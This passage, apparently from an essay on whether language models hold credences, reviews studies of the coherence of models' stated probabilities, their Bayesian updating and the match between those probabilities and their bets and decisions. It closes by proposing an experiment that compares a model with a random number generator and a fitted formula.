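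The strongest recent models give probabilities that nearly fit together as the laws of probability require, at least on some tasks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records, such as a news source's past mistakes, and asked for related probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that the source is careful, and a probability that its report is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. It should then give the report a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 probability of being true. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such sums by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

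Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate incoherence that varies with the wording from incoherence that persists. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 in log odds. GLM's discrepancy mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would remove much of it. Gemini had a persistent discrepancy of 0.28 (as a root mean square), which averaging over more wordings would not remove. A single coherent set of credences with random noise could explain GLM's answers but not Gemini's.

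Incoherence can vary greatly between models whose forecasts are about equally accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured it by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. Across 15 models, that profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

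Jensen's inequality guarantees that averaging a model's answers will improve their coherence, so the improvement is not evidence of a credence. The inequality applies because the measure of incoherence, the profit from the best set of bets against the stated probabilities, is convex. It is convex because the profit from any fixed set of bets is linear in those probabilities. For example, one wording might give an event 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, which sum to 1.2, and another might give 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 0.8. The averages, 0.55 and 0.45, are coherent. Random numbers improve in the same way but need not become coherent. If a generator gives random probabilities to four share-price ranges that exclude one another, the averages each approach 0.5, so their sum approaches 2.

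Coherence also requires a model to revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared each model's new probability with the one that Bayes' theorem gives from its earlier answers. The mean squared difference was 0.06 to 0.25, or typical gaps of 24 to 50 percentage points. These models are older and had to answer with a single letter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that models fail at such updates when they answer without reasoning. It found that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but that probabilities from separate conversations often break basic rules of probability.

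Departing from Bayes' theorem can even improve a forecast. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others, which seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, often did better on the task. The researchers conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 and treats a symptom as nine times as common among sick people as among healthy people, when the true ratio is three. Exact updating takes it to 0.9, while a more cautious rule might take it to the correct 0.75. The 0.75 would be more useful, even though it fits the model's other answers less well.

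### Actions that do not match stated beliefs

Pal and colleagues also asked the models for probabilities on open forecasting questions, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it when the market's probability is 30%. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so in fewer than half. A model might have revised its estimate after seeing the market's, but that would explain a bet on the opposite side only if the revised estimate had moved past the market's.

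The bets were consistent with one another. When the researchers changed the goal the models were to maximise, the direction of a model's bets in the two versions had a correlation of about 85% to 90%. Some stable tendency guided the bets, but the elicited probability measured it poorly. A defender can say that the question failed to elicit a real credence, while a sceptic can say that the model had separate habits for stating probabilities and betting.

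*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies a stricter test. If a stated probability contains all the model's information about a patient, then adding the model's decision should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model settings. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other three.

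This failure is compatible with a latent credence. Suppose a model's credence is 0.3, but noise makes it write 0.2. If it bases its decision on 0.3, the decision will contain information that the written number lacks. If that is the explanation, averaging several written probabilities should shrink the failure. Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to this explanation, since capable models' decisions contained little further information once z was taken into account. But Smolin and Wilder had inferred z partly from those same decisions, which makes the test easier to pass.

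Passing would not prove much by itself either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that someone who states random probabilities and acts at random also passes, because the actions carry no information about the patient. It therefore adds a second test, which checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it and one clearly violated it. Passing both tests shows only that, on those cases, a model can't be distinguished from an agent that holds the stated belief.

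### A comparison that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would put a language model, a random number generator and a simple formula through the same tests. Each would give probabilities for kidney disease under 15 wordings, and then be tested with the thresholds, bets and penalties for errors. The generator would draw a new number for every answer. The formula would combine the 12 facts, using weights fitted to the language model's written probabilities, and add enough noise to match the model's spread across wordings. The generator and the formula would both act whenever their number exceeded the threshold.

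| Test | Random numbers | Simple formula | Model with a credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average has a lower Brier loss than the average answer | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The average predicts choices on bets and thresholds | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The predictions transfer to a new framing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stated probabilities predict choices better than the fitted formula does | Fails | Fails | Passes |
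| A relevant new fact moves probabilities and choices together | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An internal change moves probabilities and choices together | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The second and third tests should compare only choices with the same threshold. A random number generator exceeds a threshold of 5% more often than one of 33%, so a score that mixed thresholds would give it credit for predictable behaviour. They should also compare the ordinary mean with other ways of combining the answers. If the ordinary mean best predicts who is ill but the log-odds average best predicts what the model will do, then the useful average and the candidate for a credence are different numbers.

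For the fifth test, the researcher could add a blood result that indicates poor kidney function. The formula does not include kidney function, so its answers would not change. She should also add an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's favourite colour, which should change neither the probabilities nor the choices. A more elaborate formula could pass the fourth and fifth tests, but each addition makes the rival explanation less simple. An interpretationist might be satisfied at this point.

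The sixth test is for the realist. The researcher would look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes high written probabilities from low ones, and add it while the model considers a bet. Changing the formula's score would have the same effect on all the model's answers, so this test cannot replace the fifth. But it can distinguish a change of credence from a general willingness to say yes. If the pattern raises the written probability from 0.15 to 0.25, the model should start to accept bets at four to one, which require a probability of 0.2, while still accepting bets at nine to one and refusing bets at two to one. It should also become less willing to bet that the patient is healthy, whereas a model that had only become more willing to bet would accept more bets on both sides.
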